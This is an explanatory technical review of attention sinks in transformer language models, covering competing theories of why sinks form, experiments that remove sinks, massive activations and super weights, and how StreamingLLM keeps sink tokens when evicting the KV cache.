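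2. Take an ordinary token directly after BOS. Only these two tokens contribute to its output, which must also be near zero. The token's own contribution, meaning its weight times its value vector, therefore has a length of at most $2\eta$. Adding tokens to a sequence can only lower an existing softmax weight, so a similar limit of $4\eta$ holds between any two ordinary tokens before the trigger.
3. If the sink is weak, some ordinary token often receives a weight of at least some fixed amount $\gamma$. Its contribution is tiny although its weight is not, so its value vector can be no longer than $4\eta/\gamma$.
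4. Among the tokens with such tiny values are two that differ in just one content entry. Put each of them in turn between BOS and the trigger. The two correct averages differ by a fixed amount, but nearly all of the model's output now comes from the trigger's value vector, which is the same both times. The model can change the length of that vector but not its direction, and with at least two content entries there is always a pair of tokens for which this is not enough.

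The error therefore cannot be close to zero. This argument covers positions before the trigger. Ran-Milo shows that later positions give the trigger almost no attention, then moves the trigger to the end of the sequence so that the same argument applies.

The theorem for deeper models is much weaker. It guarantees a near-total sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions, but doesn't identify which. Trained models were consistent with this. In a model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention, while other heads had clear sinks. The theorem also assumes that layers contain only attention, with no residual connections or feed-forward networks. However, sinks still formed when Ran-Milo trained deeper models with residual connections.

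With ReLU attention, a single layer can solve the task perfectly without a sink. At the trigger, the attention score is 1 for the trigger itself and for each ordinary token before it, and all other scores are zero. Dividing by the number of tokens after BOS produces the average at the trigger and zero everywhere else. In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, softmax models put nearly all their attention on BOS at non-trigger positions, while ReLU models of similar accuracy put almost none there.

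Softmax therefore makes the sink necessary for this task, but the theorems don't show how many heads in a real model perform a similar task. Ran-Milo expects the argument to extend to heads that retrieve one marked token, such as the apostrophe head, but has not worked out the full class of tasks. The requirement on real heads is also looser, because a little noise from one head may do no harm, and other parts of the network could cancel it.

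### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues agree that sinks produce no-ops, but they look for the benefit in the network as a whole. Every attention layer blends the vectors of different tokens. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares repeated blending to stirring paints until only one colour is left. The problem is well known in graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points. These networks rarely have more than six layers, while Llama 3.1 405B has 126.

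Residual connections slow the blending by preserving each token's own vector. According to Barbero and colleagues, sinks slow it further and so prevent over-mixing, the loss of differences between tokens. They measure mixing by asking how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter the vector of a later token $j$ after $L$ layers, and they prove an upper limit:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

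$v$ is a token's vector in the residual stream, and $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight from one token to another, summed over a layer's heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the two tokens are the same. The sum runs over every path information can take from token $i$ to token $j$, moving up one layer at a time.

A sink removes weight from these paths. The first token can attend only to itself, so the change never reaches it, and attention to it passes none of the change on. Suppose a model has ten layers with one head each, and we ignore $C$. For a late token, the total is the sum of the products over all source tokens except the first. If no token attends to the first one, each layer doubles the total, which reaches $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If every token attends to the first one with a weight of 0.9, each layer multiplies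 the total by only 1.1, and it reaches about 2.6.

This is an upper limit, so it shows that strong sinks restrict mixing, but not that mixing becomes harmful without them. It also holds the attention weights fixed, although changing a word changes them too. Too little sensitivity can also be a problem. Lee describes graph networks in which a point responds so little to a distant one that useful information never arrives.

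Barbero and colleagues tested this effect in Gemma 7B by changing "greatest writer" to "best writer" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. With BOS at the start, the change affected the other tokens' vectors only slightly. Without BOS, it spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother. They also asked the model to add up increasingly long lists of numbers. The final vectors of different tokens stayed further apart with BOS than without it, and this difference grew as the lists got longer.

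Both results fit the over-mixing account, but removing BOS also gives the model unfamiliar input. Small models trained with BOS always as the first token became far worse at predicting text without it, so some of the extra mixing in Gemma may come from the model malfunctioning on such input. The word-change test also used only one pair of prompts.

### Longer contexts and larger models

If sinks restrain mixing, models with longer contexts or more layers should need stronger ones. Barbero and colleagues tested the prediction about context length by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training sequences. The models reached similar validation losses, but those trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and the sink rate rose with sequence length until it levelled off.

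Context length also matters under the no-op account, because softmax divides attention between the sink and all the irrelevant tokens. To keep the same weight against ten times as many tokens, the sink's score must rise by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Heads trained on long texts would therefore learn higher-scoring sinks even if over-mixing were not a problem.

Barbero and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 model on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts, using a sink-rate threshold of 0.8. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the average number of heads per layer below that threshold.

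| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink rate | Heads per layer without a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 46% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78% | 28 |

The sink rate rises with size, as the over-mixing account predicts. But the larger models have more heads per layer, longer vectors and more parameters as well as more layers, so the comparison can't show that depth is responsible. The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model but, as the last column shows, the same number without a strong sink. Another possible explanation is therefore that larger models have more specialised heads, each of which is not needed for most text.

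### Sinks that label tokens

The sinks described so far are useful because their value vectors are close to zero. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) argue in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* that some sinks instead tag tokens, through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches a group of tokens when they all attend to it. Its value vector then adds the same large entry to each token's vector. This shared tag stays in the residual stream, where deeper layers can use it to treat the tokens as a group.

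A search for the mechanism in Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs fell into two clusters according to which sink each token attended to. Similar clusters were still visible in layer 17, so the grouping persists, but this doesn't show that later layers use it. Tokens that attend to the same sink also tend to be near each other in the text, which could itself make their vectors similar.

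Zhang and colleagues also analysed a two-layer attention model that has to average the numbers after a separator. For the input 7, 1, separator, 2, 4, the correct answer is 3. In the first layer, the numbers after the separator attend to it and receive a large tag. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to the tagged numbers and ignores everything else, so the model outputs their average.

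Their theorem shows that a model with particular weights gives the right answer, which proves that tagging is one way to solve the task. They describe this as a proof that averaging requires the mechanism, but the theorem doesn't show that every solution must use tagging. Ran-Milo proved that kind of necessity for the trigger task.

Their other evidence comes from pruning, which makes a model smaller by setting many of its weights to zero. They compared OATS, a method that preserves simple large-scale patterns in the weight matrices, with Wanda and SparseGPT, which do not. After 50% pruning, the OATS version of Phi-3 Medium kept a late-layer sink that the other two versions lost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, all three scored about the same when the prompt contained no worked examples. With up to five examples, the OATS model scored higher than the other two, and the SparseGPT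 model did not improve. Tags that separate one example from the next would explain this difference, but the pruning methods changed weights throughout the model, so the lost sinks may not be the cause.

Zhang and colleagues use tagging to explain sinks that appear later in a text. They accept other explanations for the first-token sink and don't present tagging as a rival to the no-op account. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also reports that some later sinks differ fundamentally from BOS sinks, but leaves open what causes them and whether they affect performance.

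### Compression valleys

Sinks are strongest in the same layers as another unexplained pattern, called a compression valley. In these middle layers, if all of a text's token vectors are stacked into a matrix, a single direction accounts for most of the matrix's squared length. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces both patterns to massive activations.

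They prove that one very long vector is enough to produce the valley. Let $M$ be the squared length of the BOS vector and $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. The share of the total that lies along the main direction, $p_1$, satisfies

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with BOS. If BOS has length 1,000 and there are 1,000 other tokens of length 10, then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 100,000. The share is at least 91% even if none of the other vectors line up with BOS at all.

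In the compressed layers the researchers measured, $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$, so the valley mostly reflects the length of one vector. The valley is therefore weak evidence that the model has compressed the information in its other tokens.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the common cause in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first feed-forward network adds to BOS, which kept the BOS vector within about twice the length of the others. The valley disappeared, and the sink rate fell from 85–100% to zero throughout the network. In some other models, though, sinks survived without the valley. Sun and colleagues had also trained models that kept their sinks with much smaller activations, so compression is unlikely to be why sinks exist.

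Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build on these results with a broader theory called Mix-Compress-Refine. In roughly the first fifth of the network, heads spread their attention widely and tokens exchange information. Massive activations then appear, and sinks largely stop the exchange until about 85% of the way through. In the last layers, the tokens' vectors become similar in length and many heads focus on particular positions, such as the previous token. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors work best on those from the middle layers, while next-word predictions keep improving to the end.

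The theory fits the idea that sinks slow mixing, but the classifier results don't test that idea because they don't compare models with and without sinks. The location of the sinks is also less settled than the three phases imply. Barbero and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 and found that the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models were more active than the rest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used 0.3, which may account for the difference.

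### Sinks as a volume control

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that a sink's main effect is on the size of everything else. If the sink has weight $\alpha_s$ and a value vector near zero, the head's output is

$$o \approx (1 - \alpha_s)\sum_{j \ne s} \beta_j v_j, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_s}$$

Because the weights $\beta_j$ sum to 1, the weighted sum is the output the head would produce without the sink. A sink weight of 0.5 halves that output, and a weight of 0.97 cuts it to 3%. As the sink weight approaches 1, the head approaches a no-op.

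Qiu and colleagues found a similar effect in normalisation. In many models, a few dimensions of the residual stream, which they call residual sinks, have large values for almost every token, not just the first. Like a massive activation, a large value in one of these dimensions makes RMSNorm shrink the rest of the vector. After normalisation, the model multiplies the large value by a small learned constant, which almost erases it. In one model this constant fell to 0.004, compared with about 1 for most dimensions. Like an attention sink, a residual sink changes the scale of other signals while contributing little of its own.

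To test whether models need this rescaling, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. In some runs they clipped the residual stream, capping its values at a limit. In others they used gated attention, which multiplies attention output by a learned factor and so gives the model another way to reduce that output.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
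| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipped at 100 | – | training failed |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |

Clipping activations at 100 made training fail in the standard model, but the gated model trained almost normally with activations clipped at 10. This suggests that the standard model needs large activations mainly to turn attention down, and that a model with a gate for this purpose can do without them.

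Results with Dynamic Tanh conflict. Under this function a large entry can't shrink the others, and the model Qiu and colleagues trained with it had a much worse loss. But the Dynamic Tanh model that Sun and colleagues trained predicted text as well as the standard design and kept its sinks. The two groups used different model sizes and training settings, so it is unclear whether rescaling through normalisation is essential or just useful in some setups. Qiu and colleagues also say they did not investigate why networks need to rescale their signals.

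### Where the explanations disagree

Over-mixing is not necessary for a sink to form. The one-layer models of both Guo and Ran-Milo developed strong sinks, in Ran-Milo's case on sequences of only 16 tokens. A one-layer model doesn't mix tokens repeatedly, so a sink would be of little use there if its only purpose were to prevent over-mixing.

The no-op account, too, is hard to reconcile with one result. The models that Barbero and colleagues trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks, although their heads presumably also met text with nothing relevant in it. Ordinary training doesn't require a head to output exactly zero, and averaging a few irrelevant values may do too little harm to matter. Training models that differ only in depth would distinguish between the two explanations better than the Llama comparison does, because a shallow model mixes its tokens fewer times but can attend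 to just as many irrelevant ones.

The explanations also differ on how much sinks should vary with the text. Under the no-op account, a head's attention should move off the sink when its trigger appears, whereas sinks that limit mixing in general could be present all the time. The apostrophe head and the GitHub head both move off the sink when their triggers appear. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts from a set of 20,000 web texts and found that sink strength in the middle and late layers of Pythia 410M depended on the prompt, while the amount of mixing in the early layers hardly changed. This favours the no-op account, although some texts might also need stronger limits on mixing than others.

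The value vectors distinguish no-ops from tags, because a no-op needs a value close to zero and a tag has to change the tokens that receive it. The evidence favours no-ops for sinks at the start of a text, since the first token's value vector is short and heads in Gu and colleagues' experiments mostly put little attention on an extra key with a large value. Tagging remains plausible for sinks later in the text.

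If models learn sinks only because heads need a way to do nothing, then giving heads another way to do nothing should stop ordinary tokens from serving as sinks. This happened with ReLU attention in the small experiments, and Gu and colleagues found the same with a form of sigmoid attention in models of up to 1 billion parameters. These results fit the volume-control account equally well, because both changes let a head lower its output directly. They also don't rule out over-mixing, since a head that can switch itself off no longer needs a sink to limit mixing.

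The evidence from larger models conflicts. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, every head has a learned score that can absorb attention without adding anything to the output. Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS has neither sinks on real tokens nor massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both in the 20-billion-parameter version, with BOS sinks mainly in the middle layers. They suggest that the model still uses BOS to add a constant signal, which the learned score can't do because it has no value vector. Qiu and colleagues averaged attention over all layers, which could hide sinks that appear in only some layers but is less likely to hide a massive activation. If the BOS sinks are real, models have some reason to form sinks even when their heads have another way to do nothing.

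## What breaks when the sink is removed

There are three ways to remove a sink from a trained model: delete the token from the input, erase the massive activation in its residual stream, or edit its key so that other tokens stop attending to it. Erasing the activation made LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5-Omni models useless. Deleting the token did similar damage to small models that had always relied on it, but in other models a different token became the sink and performance barely dropped. Editing the key usually did less harm.

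### The arithmetic of removal

In the earlier worked example, the sink in an idle head holds 97% of the attention weight. Removing it raises the weight on each of the four ordinary tokens from about 0.7% to 25%, so their combined contribution to the output grows 38-fold.

In general, removing a sink with weight $\alpha_s$ multiplies the other tokens' contribution by

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha_s}$$

which is 2 for a weight of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. A busy head hardly changes: if its sink holds only 5% of the weight, removing it strengthens the rest of the output by about 5%. The damage therefore falls mainly on idle heads, and large models have many of them. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of heads give BOS more than 0.8 of their attention on average, so removing it would amplify their other output at least fivefold.

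How much harm irrelevant value vectors do depends partly on their directions. If four vectors of length 1 all point the same way, their average also has length 1. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and their average has a length of about 0.5. With 10,000 randomly directed vectors, the average has a length of about 0.01. Irrelevant values may therefore do less harm in long inputs, unless they share a direction, because a shared component doesn't cancel. We can use this arithmetic to identify the heads at risk, but we need experiments to measure how well the rest of the model compensates.

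### Deleting the token

Barbero and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each, and varied how the BOS token appeared in training. Training sequences have a fixed length and often contain several documents joined together. In some runs BOS always came first in the sequence, and in another it marked the start of each document. Some runs also used intra-document masking, which stops tokens from attending to earlier documents. They then tested the models on 100 held-out texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, with and without BOS at the start.

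| BOS in training | Intra-document masking | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (end-of-document marker only) | No | 65% | 65% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Always first | No | 91% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Always first | Yes | 91% | 0% | 2.67 | 7.78 |
| At the start of each document | Yes | 83% | 50% | 2.67 | 2.68 |

In the first row, the end-of-document marker replaced BOS in the test. The two models trained with BOS always in first position predicted text far worse without it. A rise in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 means perplexity rose from about 15 to about 1,900. The other two models predicted text almost as well as before.

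The loss of their sinks may not be why the two models failed. They had never seen an input without BOS, and the unfamiliar input could have caused both the loss of the sink and the bad predictions. The model in the last row probably saw such inputs in training, because cutting text into fixed-length sequences splits some documents, and the second part of a split document starts without BOS. That model also kept a first-token sink in half of its heads. A better test would leave BOS in place and stop other tokens from attending to it.

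The runs show that a model trained without BOS can perform almost as well as one trained with it. A low first-token sink rate also isn't harmful in itself. Another model, trained with intra-document masking and no BOS, had a sink rate of only 28%, and its loss of 2.67 was as low as any in the table.

### Sinks that move

A model may also keep a sink that the first-token sink rate doesn't detect. Mistral-7B-v0.3 seemed to lose nearly all its sinks when Peng and colleagues removed BOS. But *House of Cards* (2024) shows an example in which Mistral-7B, without BOS, has its massive activations at the first period instead of the first token. Adding BOS moves them to BOS. If version 0.3 behaves the same way, removing BOS moved its sink to a punctuation mark.

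Models differ in how many tokens can play this role. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports massive activations only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appeared at the first period or line break. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they could appear at several kinds of punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and".

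Ran-Milo argues that if an intervention suppresses a sink but keeps softmax, heads may lose their no-op, or the model may recreate the sink at another position, head or layer.

Many models already have weaker, secondary sinks later in the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* examines these across 11 model families and traces them to particular feed-forward networks in the middle layers. These networks turn a token's vector towards the direction of the main sink. The length of the resulting vector determines how much attention the token attracts and for how many layers it remains a sink. The main sink weakens in the layers where secondary sinks appear, so they may take over part of its function, but this overlap alone doesn't show that they could replace it if it were removed.

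Ran-Milo notes that diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens in parallel, also have sinks. These models typically have no causal mask, so the first position has no built-in advantage, and a lost sink might be easier to replace. The results of deleting sinks in left-to-right models may therefore not apply to them.

### Erasing the activation

In their 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B on unchanged input up to the layer where massive activations first appear, replaced those activations with a fixed value, and ran the remaining layers as usual. In LLaMA2-7B this changed at most four numbers, two at the first token and two at the first period or line break. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests, on which guessing would score about 40%.

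| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 69.0% | 4.88 | 71.9% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.8% | 5,729 | 37.5% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.9% | 4.88 | 71.9% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their average over 100 other texts (last row) worked as well as keeping the real values, so the models needed the massive activations but not any information in them about the particular text.

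Removing the large entries changes the token's value as well as the attention it receives. Normalisation no longer shrinks the rest of the token's vector to near zero, so its key and value depend on ordinary content again. The key used to match nearly every query and no longer does, and any attention the token still receives may add a value of normal size to the output.

Neither model had ever run its later layers without massive activations, so this experiment put both in an unfamiliar internal state, even though the input was familiar. The collapse therefore shows how much these trained models depend on massive activations, not that every transformer needs them. Models trained with sandwich normalisation, as described earlier, predict text just as well with much smaller activations.

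### Deleting a single weight

Removing one of a model's billions of weights can cause a similar collapse. Mengxia Yu and colleagues traced massive activations to individual entries in the output matrices of feed-forward networks, and called these entries super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletions in five models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

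| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |

OLMo-7B still answered most questions correctly even though its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. The questions only require the model to rank the right answer above a few alternatives, which is much easier than predicting text.

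Five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, showed no effect, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all models collapse in this way. But in these five they deleted the two largest weights, while in the first five they used the positions that Yu and colleagues had found by tracing activation spikes. A large weight isn't necessarily the one that produces the spike, so the models that showed no effect may have super weights that the deletions missed.

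Changing such weights can harm the model even if none are deleted. Fine-tuning only the 100 largest weights in OLMo-1B, with the rest frozen, lowered accuracy from 61% to 25%. Fine-tuning 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised it from 61% to 64%. This is weaker evidence than the deletions, though, because many of the 100 weights may have nothing to do with sinks.

The deletions don't isolate the sink, because a weight acts on every token that passes through its layer. Some of the damage may come from effects on other tokens. Subramanian and colleagues also measured the models' predictions but not their attention.

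### One token in an omni-model

Changing activations at a single token avoids that problem. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, tried this in Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes video, audio and text together. They identified the dimensions of the residual stream with the largest activations, disabled them at different tokens, and tested the model on AVHBench, which checks whether a model reports sights or sounds that aren't in a video.

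| Where the dimensions were disabled | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 71.6% |
| All tokens | 0% |
| Only the main sink | 0% |
| One random token flagged by a looser definition of a sink | 69.9% |
| All tokens flagged by the looser definition, except the main sink | 71.1% |

Disabling the dimensions at the main sink alone did as much damage as disabling them everywhere. The model scored zero on every part of the test. Guessing on yes-or-no questions such as "Is the helicopter visible?" would give the right answer about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. Disabling the same dimensions at many other tokens hardly mattered, so the model depended on their values at the main sink in particular.

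### Cutting off the attention

Yoo and colleagues also weakened the sink without changing its residual stream, by setting the largest entry of its key to zero. This greatly reduced attention to the sink across layers. They then repeated the test with the five and ten largest entries. The table shows accuracy on AVUT and DailyOmni, two sets of questions about videos with sound, for Qwen2.5-Omni and a second model, video-SALMONN2+.

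| Key entries set to zero | Qwen2.5-Omni, AVUT | Qwen2.5-Omni, DailyOmni | SALMONN2+, AVUT | SALMONN2+, DailyOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 48.6% | 51.1% | 37.8% |
| 5 | 59.9% | 47.3% | 40.2% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 58.9% | 45.5% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

Qwen2.5-Omni lost about 5 percentage points when most of the attention to the sink disappeared, but it had failed completely when the activation disappeared. The two experiments used different tests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. SALMONN2+ was more fragile, and zeroing five or more entries halved its DailyOmni score.

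If idle heads write full-strength averages, it is surprising that Qwen2.5-Omni still works at all. One possible reason is that videos produce thousands of tokens, and irrelevant values may mostly cancel when a head averages that many. Some heads may also have kept enough attention on the sink to keep their output small. The experiment doesn't directly support either explanation, and a similar edit to a text-only model with short prompts could do more damage.

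Irrelevant values may explain only part of the loss of accuracy. Yoo and colleagues argue that the sink also adds a useful shared signal to tokens' outputs, because nearly every token attends to it and its value vector is short but not zero. Turning the heads' outputs slightly towards this vector raised all three AVHBench scores by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. These gains are small, but they suggest that a sink sometimes does more than let a head output nothing.

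### When another sink remains

Vision-language models often have sinks among both their text tokens and their image tokens. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten of these models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* and found that the keys of image sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. To test whether this direction causes the attention, they copied the text sink's key onto eight random image tokens. Those tokens then received 91% to 97% of all attention to the image.

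To remove the image sinks, Zhang and colleagues set the part of each sink's key along this direction to the median for image tokens, leaving the value vectors unchanged. The table shows the results for the four models that have strong image sinks and whose layers can all reach the text sink. The test, V*, consists of questions about small details in large images.

| Model | Question's attention to text sink | Accuracy | Answers unchanged |
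|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% | 97% |

The attention went back to the text sink, and the models gave nearly the same answers. In two of the models, the researchers also applied the edit at every step of a chain of reasoning up to 192 tokens long. The predictions stayed close to the unedited model's throughout, so small errors did not build up.

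The image sinks were easy to remove because they contributed little. In these four models they took 29% to 77% of the attention to the image in the layer where they were strongest, but the vector they contributed was only 3% to 16% as long as the heads' full output vector. The text sink's vector was 38% to 66% as long. Removing the text sink would therefore remove a substantial part of those heads' output, as well as their main way to keep that output small. The experiment shows only that a model can do without spare sinks while the text sink remains.

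Forcing the freed attention onto the rest of the image didn't help either. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised attention to the relevant object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed flat and the output changed more than it did under the key edit. The model apparently had no need elsewhere for the attention that had gone to the sinks.

Two smaller models seem to contradict this, but the edit itself probably caused their lower scores. Qwen3-VL-2B lost 7 points on V* and 13 to 14 points on another test. In one early layer, the edit had accidentally created a new concentration of attention on image tokens. When Zhang and colleagues left the first quarter of the layers unedited, accuracy on V* recovered to 65%, compared with 66% in a second run of the unedited model.

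Gemma-4 is an exception to the pattern. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so a large image pushes the text sink out of the window and image tokens replace it. Reducing the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261 brought the text before it back into the window. That text then received 37% to 49% of the attention from the question, and the strongest image token's share fell by at least two-thirds. Unlike the image sinks in the other models, Gemma-4's have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output in their layers.

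The removal test is limited evidence of how much Gemma-4 relies on its image sinks, because the edit barely weakened them. In the 12-billion-parameter version, the strongest token's share of image attention fell only from 15% to 13%. Even so, 15% of that version's answers changed, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. The size of the sinks' contribution is better evidence that Gemma-4 relies on them than the small drop in accuracy is.

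### Removing heads that use the sink

An idle head writes too much when its sink is removed. Deleting a head that attends mostly to the sink only changes its output from nearly zero to exactly zero. Several research groups have therefore treated such heads as redundant and pruned them to make models smaller.

Yoo and colleagues removed attention heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time and measured the change in its overall AVHBench score. Removing a head in layer 15 that gave the sink 76% of its attention raised the score by 1.4 percentage points. Removing a head in layer 24 that gave the sink 78% lowered the score by 3.9 points, and removing one in layer 16 that gave the sink 88% lowered it by 2.7 points. Changes of about one point on a single test could be noise, but the larger losses suggest that some of these heads are useful.

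A head's average attention weight on the sink doesn't show whether the head can be pruned safely. The head in Llama 2-7B that becomes active on computer code would look redundant if it were measured only on Wikipedia articles. A head that averages 90% of its attention on the sink might be idle on every token, or it might ignore the sink on one token in ten and do something essential there. A pruning method therefore has to measure the head's output on the inputs that activate it.

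## Streaming, cache eviction and long inputs

A model that keeps generating text eventually has to discard part of its KV cache, because the cache grows with every token. The simplest method is to drop the oldest tokens, which usually include the sink. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues found that this ruined the predictions of some models, and that keeping the first four tokens prevented it. Many systems now keep the sink when they shrink the cache, but this doesn't give the model access to the text it has discarded. A sink is also harder to maintain in a longer input, because it competes with more tokens.

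### Why a sliding window fails

A sliding-window cache stores the keys and values of a fixed number of recent tokens and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives, so memory use and time per token stay constant. Xiao and colleagues tested this on a book of 65,000 tokens. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised the perplexity only to 5.60.

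The failure begins as soon as the first tokens leave the cache, because idle heads lose their sink and softmax spreads the sink's weight over the remaining tokens. The oldest remaining token can't serve as the sink because the early layers never marked it as a first token.

This probably also explains why a slower method works, in which the model recomputes the keys and values for the whole window at every new token instead of reusing stored ones. The oldest token in the window is then the first token of the input, so it can become a sink. The computation for each new token grows with the square of the window's length.

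Eviction is in one way a cleaner test than deleting BOS from the input. The model still processes the first token as usual, so an unfamiliar opening can't explain the damage.

The damage varied greatly between models. The table shows perplexity on 400,000 tokens from books, with a total cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2 and 2,048 for the others.

| Initial tokens kept | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Llama-2-7B |
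|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.90 | 460.29 | 21.62 | 3,359.95 |
| 1 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 11.95 | 11.88 |
| 2 | 12.12 | 15.00 | 12.09 | 10.51 |
| 4 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 9.59 |
| 8 | 12.12 | 14.98 | 12.02 | 9.54 |

Falcon and Pythia became clearly worse without their first tokens but did not collapse. The table also shows that the usual choice of keeping four tokens comes from Llama-2, since one was enough for the other three models. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training sequences don't all begin with the same one. Llama-2's developers added BOS before cutting the text into training sequences, so most sequences began with an arbitrary token.

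### The StreamingLLM algorithm

StreamingLLM needs no retraining. For each new token, it does the following:

1. It keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens permanently.
2. It fills the rest of the cache with the most recent tokens and drops the oldest of these when the cache is full.
3. It numbers the tokens by their place in the cache, not by their place in the original text.
4. It computes attention over the cached tokens as usual.

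Suppose the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the model is processing token 9. StreamingLLM gives these eight tokens the positions 0 to 7. If they kept their original positions, the distance between the newest token and the sink would keep growing until it exceeded any distance the model was trained on.

The third step requires a model that encodes relative positions. Llama-2, Falcon and Pythia use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. StreamingLLM stores the keys unrotated and rotates them at every step. MPT instead lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, so StreamingLLM only has to measure that distance within the cache.

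On texts of 20,000 tokens, the method predicted about as well as recomputing the window and was up to 22.2 times faster per token. Xiao and colleagues then ran it on 4 million tokens of concatenated books, using models from all four families with up to 70 billion parameters, and perplexity stayed stable throughout.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested chat models on a continuous stream of school science questions. Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.4% of the easier set correctly with StreamingLLM, 91.3% when it saw each question separately, and 0.1% with a plain sliding window.

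### Training a dedicated sink token

If models spread their sinks because they lack a consistent first token, then supplying one should concentrate the sink there. Xiao and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training models with 160 million parameters from scratch. One was a standard model, and the others had one or two learned sink tokens at the start of every training sample. The table shows perplexity on one book with a cache of 1,024 tokens. The initial tokens include any learned sink tokens.

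| Initial tokens kept | Standard model | One sink token | Two sink tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.87 | 1,235 | 1,262 |
| 1 | 18.49 | 18.01 | 25.73 |
| 2 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.05 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.02 | 18.05 |

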